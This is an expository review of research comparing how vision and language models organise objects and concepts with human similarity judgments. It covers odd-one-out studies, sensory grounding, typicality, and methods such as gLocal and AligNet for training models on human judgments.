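A general claim about a model's concept space needs at least three tasks with different formats. With only two, researchers can find a disagreement but can't tell which task caused it. If Suresh and colleagues had used only triplets and pair ratings, they would have found that GPT-3's maps disagreed, but they needed the property lists to identify the pair ratings as the likely problem. Odd-one-out questions and reference triplets shouldn't count as two formats, since Studdiford and colleagues found that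 they give similar structures.

In at least one format, the study should also use a second instruction, such as judging similarity by size as well as by kind. That makes four sets of judgments from people and four from the model. Researchers should repeat each set to measure its reliability, and include enough categories, with enough items in each, to compare the maps within categories too. The model's maps for different formats should agree with each other about as well as people's do, after allowing for noise. Its maps for size and kind should differ, and each should match people's map for the same instruction.

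## Where vision models organize objects differently from people

The best vision models label ImageNet photographs at least as accurately as people do, but their judgments of which objects are alike match people's much less closely. On the THINGS odd-one-out task, guessing gives 33.3% and the noise ceiling is about 67%. The best zero-shot score in a large comparison by Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues was 54%, and some models scored 37%.

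### Training matters more than size

The comparison covered more than 70 models, including ImageNet classifiers, self-supervised models and image-text models such as CLIP. The highest-scoring model was ViT-G/14, a very large classifier that Google trained on about three billion photographs.

A vision model's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs hardly predicted how well it agreed with people's odd-one-out choices (r = 0.10). To check whether the odd-one-out format was responsible, the researchers built a second task in the same format, but with right answers determined by category labels. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with performance on that task, so the weak correlation is specific to human judgments.

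Some of the models differed in only one respect, which helps to separate the causes:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|
| *Same objective, different architectures* | | |
| Inception-V1 | 73.6% | 50.4% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 74.7% | 50.7% |
| NASNet-L | 80.8% | 51.7% |
| *Same architecture (ResNet-50), different objectives* | | |
| Standard softmax | 76.9% | 50.9% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 45.8% |
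| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 52.8% |

Changing the architecture shifted agreement by about one point. Label smoothing, which trains a classifier to give the correct label slightly less than full probability, lowered agreement by five points even though the model classified photographs slightly better.

The training objective also mattered among self-supervised models. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which are trained to push the embeddings of different photographs apart, scored 47% to 48%. Barlow Twins and SwAV, which are not, scored about 42%, although they were better at ImageNet classification.

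Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues conclude that training on larger and more diverse datasets improves agreement with people, but the improvement is clear only after linear probing. One version of CLIP had a zero-shot score of 46.7%, lower than the 50.5% for AlexNet, a much older and smaller classifier. After probing, CLIP scored 60.6% and AlexNet 53.8%.

Zero-shot accuracy probably understates how well CLIP captures clear-cut similarities. On triplets where people almost always agree, ImageNet classifiers and self-supervised models disagreed with people about the odd one out 10% to 30% of the time, while CLIP almost never did. CLIP therefore disagrees with people mostly on triplets that people also disagree about among themselves.

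Takahashi and colleagues, using unsupervised alignment, also found that CLIP's maps matched the human map well for both single objects and categories. Self-supervised models did worse on both, although their objects still formed groups that resembled human categories.

Later work supports the finding about size. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained three sizes of vision transformer (ViT) on ImageNet. The smallest scored 39.3% on THINGS, while the two larger ones scored about 35%, barely better than guessing.

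The finding about data holds up less well. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (Linhardt, Morik and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. The best layers scored only 43% to 45%, about the same as self-supervised models trained on ImageNet. Probing improved the scores, but not to the level of image-text models. Stable Diffusion is trained to remove noise from pictures, and these results suggest that a large and varied dataset isn't enough without a suitable objective.

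### Which human dimensions models miss

An overall score can hide large differences between kinds of object. To find them, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used the 45 dimensions VICE had found in the human judgments. They kept only the triplets for which VICE predicted the human choice correctly, so a perfect model could score 100%. They then assigned each triplet to the dimension with the highest combined value for the two objects people paired. For example, a triplet in which people paired two foods would usually belong to the food dimension.

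Models captured food and animals fairly well but did poorly on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. ImageNet models did worst on these two groups, while image-text models and ViT-G/14 did much better. ViT-G/14 was trained on category labels without captions, so captions aren't necessary for this improvement. They probably still help, because a crown and a throne look nothing alike but often appear in the same texts.

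More diverse training didn't improve scores in every category. Image-text models had some of the lowest zero-shot scores for vehicles, and the best ImageNet model scored higher than ViT-G/14 on tools, technology, paper and liquids.

The researchers also tested whether a linear regression could predict each human dimension from a model's embeddings. For most models, the regression explained more than 70% of the variance in the dimensions that matter most in human judgments, but it did worse on less important dimensions. Most models therefore contain much of the information behind people's main distinctions, even when that information has little effect on the similarities between their embeddings.

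### People rely on meaning, networks more on looks

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, treated a network as if it were a participant in the THINGS experiment. They chose VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014 that is common in research on human vision, and used 24,102 photographs of the 1,854 objects. The comparison had four steps:

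1. They recorded VGG-16's activations for every photograph in the layer just before the output.
2. They drew 20 million random triplets and used dot products to find the network's odd one out in each.
3. They fitted VICE to these choices and, separately, to 4.7 million human choices.
4. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each one was mainly visual (such as "round" or "green"), mainly semantic (such as "food-related"), a mixture or unclear.

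VICE produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network VGG-16. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while most of VGG-16's were visual or a mix of visual and semantic. Four other networks, including CLIP, also relied more on visual properties than people did, though the difference was smaller for CLIP.

The experts worked in the researchers' own laboratory, so Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues checked the experts' ratings using word embeddings learned only from text. Such embeddings should predict semantic dimensions better than visual dimensions, and this check found a similar difference between people and networks.

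Another possible explanation is that the original instructions, which told people to focus on the object, drew their attention away from colour and background. To test this, the researchers asked new participants to judge 300 triplets by the whole image. Their choices did not differ measurably from those of people who focused on the object.

### Dimensions that only seem to match

The similarity matrices of people and VGG-16 correlated at 0.55, and the best-matched pair of dimensions correlated at 0.80. Some of the network's dimensions therefore seemed to have close human counterparts. To test this, the researchers looked for photographs that scored high on one dimension of a matched pair and low on the other.

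In one pair of human and network dimensions, both seemed to be about animals. Animals consistently scored high on the human dimension, but some scored very low on the network's, where cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high. In another pair, the human dimension covered string-like things, while the network's also included other objects, possibly because they were thin and curved.

Standard tools for interpreting networks had not revealed these mismatches. When the researchers generated pictures to score as high as possible on one of the network's dimensions, the pictures fitted the label people had given it. But the highest-scoring pictures can all be animals even if many other animals score low on that dimension. A label based on those pictures is therefore weak evidence that a network has the same concept as people.

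People and a network can also make the same choice based on different dimensions. To find which dimension mattered most for each triplet, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the probability of the choice changed. Across 10 million triplets, the most important dimension was most often semantic for people, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered more for VGG-16. In a sizable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons. For example, people might pair a lime with a cucumber because both are food, while the network might pair them because both are green.

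This is better evidence about the reasons for the choices than an accuracy score. It still depends on VICE's description of those choices, since nobody can remove a dimension from a person's mind.

### Broad groups are harder than class boundaries

The Levels dataset separates broad comparisons from fine ones. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues measured how often each model, before any training on human judgments, matched the majority of people:

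| Model | Coarse | Fine | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (classifier) | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| ViT-B (classifier) | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| CapPa (trained to write captions) | 43.0% | 49.4% | 70.4% |
| SigLIP (image-text) | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| DINOv1 (self-supervised) | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 (self-supervised) | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (vision-language) | 55.0% | 58.8% | 89.2% |
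| Gemini 2.5 Pro (vision-language) | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| One person | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

ViT-L matched people more often than any other model at class boundaries, but was close to guessing when all three pictures came from different categories. The way classifiers learn can explain both results. For each training photograph, the standard objective is to minimize

loss = −log P(correct label)

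The classification loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If a model assigns a 60% probability to "dog" for a photograph of a dog, the loss is the same whether the other 40% goes to "wolf" or to "teapot". Training therefore pulls pictures of one class together and separates them from other classes, but it doesn't directly reward placing dogs nearer to fish than to teapots.

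In ViT-B, lizards are close to some plants and fruits because the photographs have similar textures, colours or backgrounds. The classifier can still distinguish a green lizard from the leaf it sits on, as long as there is a boundary between the two groups. Its training doesn't require lizards to be near horses, which are also animals but look very different.

The test favours ImageNet classifiers at class boundaries, because its photographs come from ImageNet and the two matching pictures share an ImageNet label. A comparison with EcoSet suggests that this matters. EcoSet is a collection of about the same size whose creators hoped to produce models closer to human perception. Averaged over four architectures, the scores were:

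| Training data | Coarse | Fine | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 40.3% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| EcoSet | 44.1% | 46.0% | 62.5% |

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues conclude that EcoSet models agree less with people in most settings, as Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues had found on THINGS. But EcoSet models agreed more with people in six of the 12 individual comparisons, including three of the four coarse ones, so their disadvantage seems to depend on the kind of comparison.

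Untuned vision models also differ from people in which comparisons are hard for them. The researchers measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread probability over the three options, and correlated this with how long people took to answer. The correlations were between −0.01 and 0.18 for coarse triplets and between 0.21 and 0.43 for triplets at class boundaries.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came much closer to people. It agreed with the majority about as often as an individual person did on coarse and class-boundary triplets, but scored nearly five points lower than a person on fine ones. On coarse triplets, it also scored lower than vision models trained to imitate human judgments. Unlike the other models' scores, Gemini's come from prompted answers, so they don't show how the model arranges pictures internally.

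### What 162 vision models have in common

If vision models differ from people in so many ways, it is worth asking whether they all differ in the same way. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied this with 162 models and 22,248 THINGS photographs. They computed a similarity matrix S for each model and looked for a table W, with no negative entries, such that

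S ≈ W Wᵀ

W gives every photograph a value on 50 dimensions. The researchers paired each model's dimensions with those of every other model and measured how closely the pairs matched. A dimension's universality score is its average match, corrected so that 0 is the match expected by chance. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Two runs of the method on the same model typically matched at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from identical across models.

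Online participants looked at the highest-scoring photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions and judged what the photographs had in common. Among the least shared dimensions, 78% had no recognizable theme. Among the most shared, only 4% had no recognizable theme, and 80% were at least partly semantic.

Networks have both semantic and visual dimensions, and the semantic ones are more likely to recur in other networks. This is compatible with the networks' reliance on visual properties.

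As with agreement with people, universality was almost unrelated to a model's size or ImageNet accuracy, and architecture had no significant effect. But among models that shared an architecture and a set of photographs, those trained to classify objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise.

The shared dimensions account for part of the agreement with people. Models with higher average universality predicted human odd-one-out choices better (r = 0.76). This correlation could have another cause, so the researchers also split each model's dimensions into a more shared half and a less shared half. The more shared half predicted 42% of human choices and the less shared half 37%, which are about 26% and 11% of the way from guessing to the ceiling of 67.2%. The correlation across models also remained after they controlled for how strongly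 each model grouped photographs by object category.

The less shared dimensions contributed about as much to a model's own similarities as the shared ones did. This suggests that zero-shot scores are low partly because much of what makes two pictures similar in a model is specific to that model and often has no meaning that people recognize.

### Missing information or different weights?

Networks can predict human similarity judgments much better than they do zero-shot. One method is to fit a linear model that predicts each of the 49 SPoSE dimensions from a network's activations. SPoSE's choice rule then converts the dimensions predicted for new photographs into similarities.

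When the predictions of eight networks were combined, these similarities correlated at up to 0.898 with judgments that people had made separately. The 48 photographs in this test showed objects outside THINGS, so the method works for new objects as well as new pictures. Adding people's own ratings of the photographs on the 49 dimensions raised the correlation only to 0.900, so the ratings added almost no useful information to the networks' predictions.

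This is consistent with the low zero-shot scores, because the method was fitted to human judgments. The 48 objects also came from many different categories, so broad distinctions could account for much of the correlation. On sets of photographs from a single category, such as only animals or only furniture, the method reached at most 0.541.

In broad comparisons, vision models seem to differ from people mainly in how heavily they weight information they already have. The cause is harder to identify in fine comparisons. The networks may lack some of the details that people use, but the THINGS judgments also include few comparisons within a category, so we can learn little from them about which details matter.

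## Where language models organize concepts differently from people

Vision models rely on appearance more than people do, while language models tend to rely on it less. Language models sort objects into sensible categories but give little weight to colour and shape. This difference has two main interpretations. One is that text contains nearly everything a system needs to form humanlike concepts, so better models will close the remaining gaps. The other is that some parts of a concept come only from seeing, touching and moving, so a gap will remain however much text a model reads.

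### Millions of choices from two early models

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested two models, both now long out of date, on the THINGS odd-one-out task. GPT-3.5 read each object's name and a dictionary-style definition, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, an early vision-language model from Google, saw the photographs. Each model judged 4.7 million triplets, about as many as people had. The researchers then used SPoSE to turn each model's choices into a concept space, keeping 66 dimensions to match the human space.

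| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices that the dimensions predict | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Share of the reachable range | 74% | 74% | 91% |
| Objects placed in the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions needed per object | 3 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

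The third row is the normalized score. Du and colleagues report higher shares (87%, 86% and 95%) because they simply divide accuracy by the ceiling. By the normalized score, the 66 dimensions leave about a quarter of each model's predictable behaviour unexplained, compared with a tenth of people's.

The models' dimensions were easy to interpret. The researchers could give a single clear label to 60 of GPT-3.5's dimensions, 57 of Gemini's and 62 of people's. All three spaces had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. But the researchers used a lenient threshold to count matching dimensions. They only required a correlation above 0.4, and two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share just 16% of their variance.

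The models differed from people most clearly on appearance. People had dimensions for white, red and black, and for shapes such as tubes and spheres, but GPT-3.5 had no equivalents. It instead made finer distinctions between categories, such as livestock and wild animals, or frozen treats and hot drinks. Gemini had dimensions for roundness and graininess, but none for particular colours. On some triplets, people paired two objects because both were red, while GPT-3.5 paired objects by a property such as being protective.

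Part of this difference comes from the input. A definition of a tomato may not mention its colour, and the researchers found that a language model's choices were closer to people's when it was given descriptions of the photographs. But the input can't explain Gemini's missing colour dimensions, because Gemini was given the photographs themselves. Odd-one-out choices alone can't show whether Gemini detected the colours but gave them little weight, or didn't detect them at all.

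The models' choices were also noisy. GPT-3.5's answers to repeated triplets varied about as much as different people's answers, even with the sampling temperature set almost to zero.

### Emotion, the senses and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for the missing experience directly. They compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The models received the same instructions as people and rated the words on 18 dimensions:

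- Seven did not refer to a particular sense or action, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine.
- Six were sensory, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it.
- Five were motor, such as how much people experience a flower through actions of the torso.

The researchers then asked whether a model agreed with individual people at least as well as people agreed with one another. The table counts the dimensions on which they found no evidence that it agreed less:

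| Dimensions | GPT-4 | The other three models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Agreement falls from the top row to the bottom for all the models, including GPT-4. But GPT-4's answers matched individual people's answers better than those people's answers matched one another on touch, vision and the use of hands and arms, so a model without hands can still predict how much people use theirs for a given thing.

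The decline was more uneven when Xu, Peng and colleagues used RSA to compare which words were alike. For the two GPT models, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory similarities than for non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower for motor similarities. For Google's models, it was 0.21 to 0.24 lower for both sensory and motor similarities, with no significant difference between the two.

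Xu, Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak motor results. People may write less about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Training on better text could close the gap if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is. Their data don't show which is correct. They ruled out a simpler explanation, that the gap comes from the mix of concrete and abstract words, because the pattern barely changed when they controlled for concreteness.

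They also tested whether training on images helps. For each dimension, they measured how closely people's ratings on it tracked their ratings for vision. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions more closely linked to vision, and the strength of that link explained about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it explained 26%.

This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images. Its agreement with people on taste also improved, from 2.79 standard deviations below the human level to 0.05 below. People's taste ratings are almost unrelated to their vision ratings, so something other than images must have helped with taste.

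*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) compares vision-language models with their language-only counterparts. The vision-language models tended to match human brain activity better, even when they received a word without an image. This suggests that learning from pictures changes how a model represents words.

### Sensory similarity from text alone

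Text looks like a better source of sensory knowledge when models are asked a different kind of question. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT models rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudnesses, consonants, tastes and timbres. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six domains. The ratings also reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral of musical pitch, in which notes an octave apart lie close together. Training on images didn't give GPT-4 a particular advantage for colours. GPT-4's success in the unsupervised matching of colours from text codes is further evidence in favour of text.

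These results are compatible with those of Xu, Peng and colleagues because the two studies asked different questions. Marjieh and colleagues asked how sensations within one sense relate to each other, which people write about a great deal. Xu, Peng and colleagues asked how much a sense contributes to a concept. A model can learn that orange lies between red and yellow and still underestimate how much smell matters to people's idea of a flower. GPT-3.5 could also judge correctly which colours are alike without using colour to compare a tomato with a lipstick.

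### Categories without typical members

People consider some members of a category more typical than others. For most people, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models capture both the categories and these differences in typicality. They digitized three classic studies from the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and analysed the embeddings of more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

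To test the categories, they grouped each model's embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that looks for clusters whose members lie close to a shared centre. They compared these clusters with the human categories using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. All the models did better than chance, scoring about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times larger.

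To test typicality, the researchers measured how close the embedding of each item, such as "robin" or "penguin", was to the embedding of its category, "bird". The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT, but below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text. It was even lower in the layers that separated categories best. Broad categories appeared early in training. In OLMo-7B, an open model with saved training checkpoints, agreement with human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 within the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps.

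Shani and colleagues explain this as a difference in how models and people trade compression against meaning. They score a grouping by

L = I + β · D, where I = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c

Here n is the number of items and n_c is the number in cluster c. I is the amount of information, in bits, that the clusters preserve about each item's identity, so a few large clusters give a low I. For eight items in two clusters of four, I is 3 − 2, or 1 bit. D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster, and β, set to 1 here, is the weight of D. A lower L means a more efficient grouping.

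The models' clusters consistently had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient concepts that preserve more meaning and allow more flexible reasoning.

An invented example shows a problem with this conclusion. Suppose that a model places a robin at 0 on a line, a sparrow at 1, a penguin at 6 and a seal at 7:

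| Grouping | I | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, sparrow and penguin; seal | 0.81 | 5.17 | 5.98 |
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and seal | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The first grouping is by kind of animal, as people would do it, and the second is what k-means would find. The second has a much lower L because k-means searches for groupings with a small D, and people don't form categories that way. Almost any grouping chosen for other reasons would have a higher L than the k-means grouping. The lower L is therefore weak evidence that models compress concepts more than people do.

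The scale of the embeddings also causes a problem. Doubling every coordinate quadruples D and leaves I unchanged, so setting β to 1 gives D more weight in a model whose embeddings have larger coordinates, unless researchers first put all the embeddings on the same scale. Shani and colleagues found no relation between L and models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Their study didn't test whether people's inefficient categories make them more flexible, though the idea is plausible.

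The typicality result is more convincing and doesn't depend on L, but it does depend on the readout. The main comparison uses embeddings from the input layer, before the model has processed any context. This comparison shows that typicality has little influence on those embeddings, but a model might still rank birds correctly by typicality if asked.

### Signs of convergence

Richer ways of probing a model's concepts reveal more agreement with people. Xu, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 70B name objects from their descriptions, and also tested whether it was merely looking up each description. They gave it a description with a wrong label, such as a random string, and then asked it to name the object from the same description. With no other examples, the model copied the wrong label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word. The model was evidently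 using the relationships between concepts, because nothing else in the prompt contradicted the wrong label.

The activations from this task predicted human similarity judgments much better than older word embeddings did:

| Human judgments | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 999 word pairs (rank correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| THINGS triplets (accuracy) | 52.4% | 43.5% |

The second row is more surprising. People made these judgments about photographs, yet a model trained only on text came close to the 54% that the best vision model reached without fitting. The text model covered a little over half of the range between guessing and the noise ceiling.

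Xu, Zhang and colleagues also compared Llama with 66 other open models. The models that named more than 70% of the objects correctly had similar concept spaces, while those below 50% differed from one another in many ways. Models with spaces closer to Llama's tended to do better on tests of language understanding and reasoning (ρ = 0.83). This is good evidence that capable language models converge, but they could converge on a structure that people don't share. The models learn from much the same text, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

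*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) takes findings like these, together with work on brain recordings, smell and children's learning, as signs of a semantic structure that recurs across very different systems. It counts the results of Du and colleagues as strong alignment, but more than half of GPT-3.5's dimensions had no human match even at the low threshold of 0.4.

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* tests whether larger models are closer to people. Twenty people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words on dimensions such as space, emotion and animacy. The words came from stories that a speaker retold in Mandarin, but each was rated without the story. The researchers then used RSA to compare which dimensions went together. A high score therefore means that dimensions such as socialness and emotion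 are related in a model's ratings as they are in people's, but not necessarily that the model finds the same words alike.

Agreement with people rose with estimated model size, though size explained only about 16% of the variation. All four later models were significantly closer to people than GPT-3.5. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, was trained only on text, so training on images can't be the only reason for the improvement. The ordering by size relies on outside estimates, and newer models also differ in their training, so the trend is better described as progress across generations than as an effect of size.

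On individual dimensions, agreement increased with model size for all but emotion and animacy. Agreement that doesn't increase with size can still be high if smaller models already do well. In the study by Xu, Peng and colleagues, GPT-3.5's ratings of how good or bad words are had correlated with people's at 0.90. But a gap also appeared when the researchers used the ratings to predict how brain activity in 22 people listening to the stories followed the speaker's. The models' ratings diverged most from people's on animacy, emotion and socialness.

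### Consistent answers without the right pattern

*Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) shows why stable and orderly answers aren't enough evidence that a model has humanlike concepts. In the study, a model is given a secret pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, and has to help someone pick it out from 100 possible pairs by sending only one of six descriptions of size.

There are two sensible strategies. One is to send the description that fits best. For the grapefruit and the faucet, this is "about the size of a football". But that description also suits 468 of the 1,118 objects in the study. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits the pair less well but suits only 231 objects, so it is the better clue. Huynh measures how good a clue is by the probability that it gives to the right pair:

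P(pair | description) = fit to the pair / sum of its fits to all 100 pairs

The fit comes from human ratings of the objects' sizes and drops exponentially as an object's size moves away from the description. Because the list of options is short, Huynh could calculate exactly how each strategy would score, and how a random choice would score. On a scale from 0 for the worst available clue to 1 for the best, the averages over 125 items on which the two strategies disagree were:

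| Chooser | Score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.46 |
| Seven language models | 0.46 to 0.67 |
| Always the best-fitting description | 0.69 |
| Always the best clue | 1.00 |

Huynh tested small open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and scored each in three ways, for 21 results in total. In all 21, the model's choice depended on the secret pair, since it picked the same description under two orders of the options more often than its general preferences would predict. But eight of the 21 scores were statistically indistinguishable from random choice, and in five, the descriptions fit the pair worse than random ones would. The size of the consistency effect was only weakly correlated with how far a model was from random (r = 0.30).

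A simple baseline that picked the description with the most similar word embedding scored 0.64, higher than 15 of the 21 results. The models responded to something about the objects, but often not to what made a description fit or a clue informative.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Six of the eight near-random results came from base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, and Huynh tested them with a chat format they hadn't learned. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters or more beat random choice under every scoring method. Of the four kinds of descriptions Huynh tried, only the size descriptions produced reliable consistency. There are no human results yet, so nobody knows how close people would come to either strategy.

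Du and colleagues found that most of the models' dimensions reappeared when they refitted SPoSE, which shows that the models' choices were orderly. Only a comparison with people's dimensions can show whether the models organize concepts as people do. Agreement between tasks, on which GPT-3 did poorly in the study by Suresh and colleagues, has the same limitation, because a model could produce the same map of concepts in every task and that map could still differ from people's.

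### Is text enough?

There is strong evidence that models can learn the broad structure of human concepts from text alone. Models that have never seen an object still group it with related objects. They also reproduce the colour wheel, and GPT-3's property lists predict similarity judgments about as well as human lists do. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite research in which people born blind had concepts of colour that resembled those of sighted people, which also suggests that language can teach much about things a person has never seen.

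The evidence that models differ from people is strongest for how much weight they give to sensory and bodily experience. GPT-3.5 and Gemini made little use of colour when they compared objects, and most models underestimated or misjudged the role of the senses and the body. But most of these results come from models several generations old, and GPT-4 had already closed much of the gap in sensory ratings, so they are weak evidence that the gap is permanent.

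Results from 2026 suggest that part of this difference has lasted. In the study of abstract words by Chlapanis and colleagues, recent models still listed fewer emotions and internal states than people did, although their ratings of words on such dimensions were much closer to people's.

The method of answering also makes a large difference. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, on 453,642 THINGS triplets:

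| Model | Immediate answer | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% |

With a ceiling of 68.7%, the largest model reaches 11% of the reachable range when it answers immediately and 62% when it reasons first. Researchers who used only immediate answers would have concluded that the model's concepts were barely related to people's. These are small models, though, and neither study tested the leading models of late 2026 on the THINGS triplets, so we don't know how much of the gap remains in those models.

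Du and colleagues suggested that prompts could help by pointing a model to the attribute that people use, such as "red". The Qwen researchers tried this with the 4B model by naming the human dimension that mattered most in each triplet, but accuracy fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. The result suggests that a model can receive the right criterion and still not apply it as people do, although one dimension may be too crude a summary of a human choice.

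## Training models on human similarity judgments

Naming the attribute that people use doesn't reliably make a model judge as they do, so researchers have also trained models on people's judgments. Vision models already seem to have most of the information they need for broad comparisons, so a modest amount of training might be enough. But this training could make a model worse at other tasks.

### Why simple fitting does damage

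The simplest method is to fit a linear transformation of a model's embeddings to people's odd-one-out choices, as in linear probing, and then use the transformed embeddings for other tasks. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) tried this with several versions of CLIP in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* and called it the naive transform. The transformed embeddings agreed more with people's judgments but were much less useful for learning new categories from a few examples.

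The THINGS judgments mostly compare unrelated objects, so they contain little information about what separates one terrier from another. The penalty on large entries in W shrinks every direction that doesn't help predict the judgments, including directions that separate similar objects.

Suppose one coordinate represents how much animal there is in a picture and another represents ear shape. Two terriers are at (4.0, 1) and (3.8, 1), and a spaniel is at (4.0, −1). The first terrier is 0.2 from the other terrier and 2 from the spaniel. If fitting multiplies the ear coordinate by 0.05, the spaniel is only 0.1 from the first terrier and becomes its nearest neighbour, since the other terrier is still 0.2 away. Dogs are still far from canoes, so the broad layout is preserved.

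Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues found that in CLIP, only 12.2% of 50,000 ImageNet pictures kept the same nearest neighbour after the naive transform.

### gLocal: changing the layout, keeping the neighbours

Their solution, gLocal, looks for a transformation that minimizes

(1 − α) · L_global + α · L_local + λ ‖W − wI‖²

- L_global is the same loss on human judgments as in linear probing.
- L_local is large when pictures get new neighbours.
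- The last term, like the penalty in Avitan and Golan's tests, keeps W close to a table wI that scales every dimension equally. Here w is the average of W's diagonal entries.

The number α sets the balance between matching people and keeping neighbours. To calculate L_local, the researchers turn each picture's similarities to all the others into probabilities, before and after the transformation:

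L_local = −(1 / (m² − m)) Σ p_ij log q_ij

Here m is the number of pictures, p_ij is the original probability for pictures i and j, and q_ij is the new one. The probabilities come from a softmax with a small temperature, which exaggerates differences in similarity. For example, a temperature of 0.1 turns similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 into probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0.2%. Distant pictures barely count, so the transformation can move them freely.

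gLocal kept the nearest neighbour for 76.3% of pictures. The results for one large version of CLIP were:

| | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Classification from five examples per category | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

The last two rows are averages over several datasets. In anomaly detection, a system is given examples of one category and must detect pictures that don't belong to it. The score is the probability that the system ranks a random picture from outside the category as more anomalous than a random picture from inside it. Even the naive transform improved this score in two of the three CLIP models compared, so it doesn't harm every task.

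gLocal helped most with broad categories. In one test, a classifier learned 13 broad categories from five pictures each and then had to sort kinds of object that were not among its examples. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On 100 narrower categories, it rose only from 72.2% to 73.0%, and two other versions of CLIP got slightly worse on these categories and on textures. ImageNet classifiers improved on the broad categories but hardly at all elsewhere.

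The local term seems less important than the name suggests. With only the penalty that keeps W close to equal scaling, 73.7% of pictures kept their nearest neighbour. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues later found that a similar transformation worked about as well on other tasks without the local term.

### AligNet: from a few million judgments to many more

A linear transformation can only rearrange a model's final embeddings. Retraining the whole network can change more, but a network with millions of weights can easily memorize 1,854 pictures. When Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues retrained models directly on the THINGS judgments, they nearly always became worse than the originals at classifying ImageNet pictures from one example per category.

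Their method, AligNet, instead uses the human judgments to fit one model, the teacher, whose simulated judgments then train other models, the students:

1. Fit a linear transformation to the embeddings of SigLIP-So400m, a large image-text model. The targets are VICE's estimates of how people's answers to each triplet would be divided, so the teacher also learns which triplets are hard. Its accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
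2. Use the teacher to embed about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, and group them with k-means.
3. Draw 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one group and one from another.
4. Record the probability that the teacher gives to each of the three possible answers. These probabilities are called soft labels.
5. Train each student to reproduce the soft labels.
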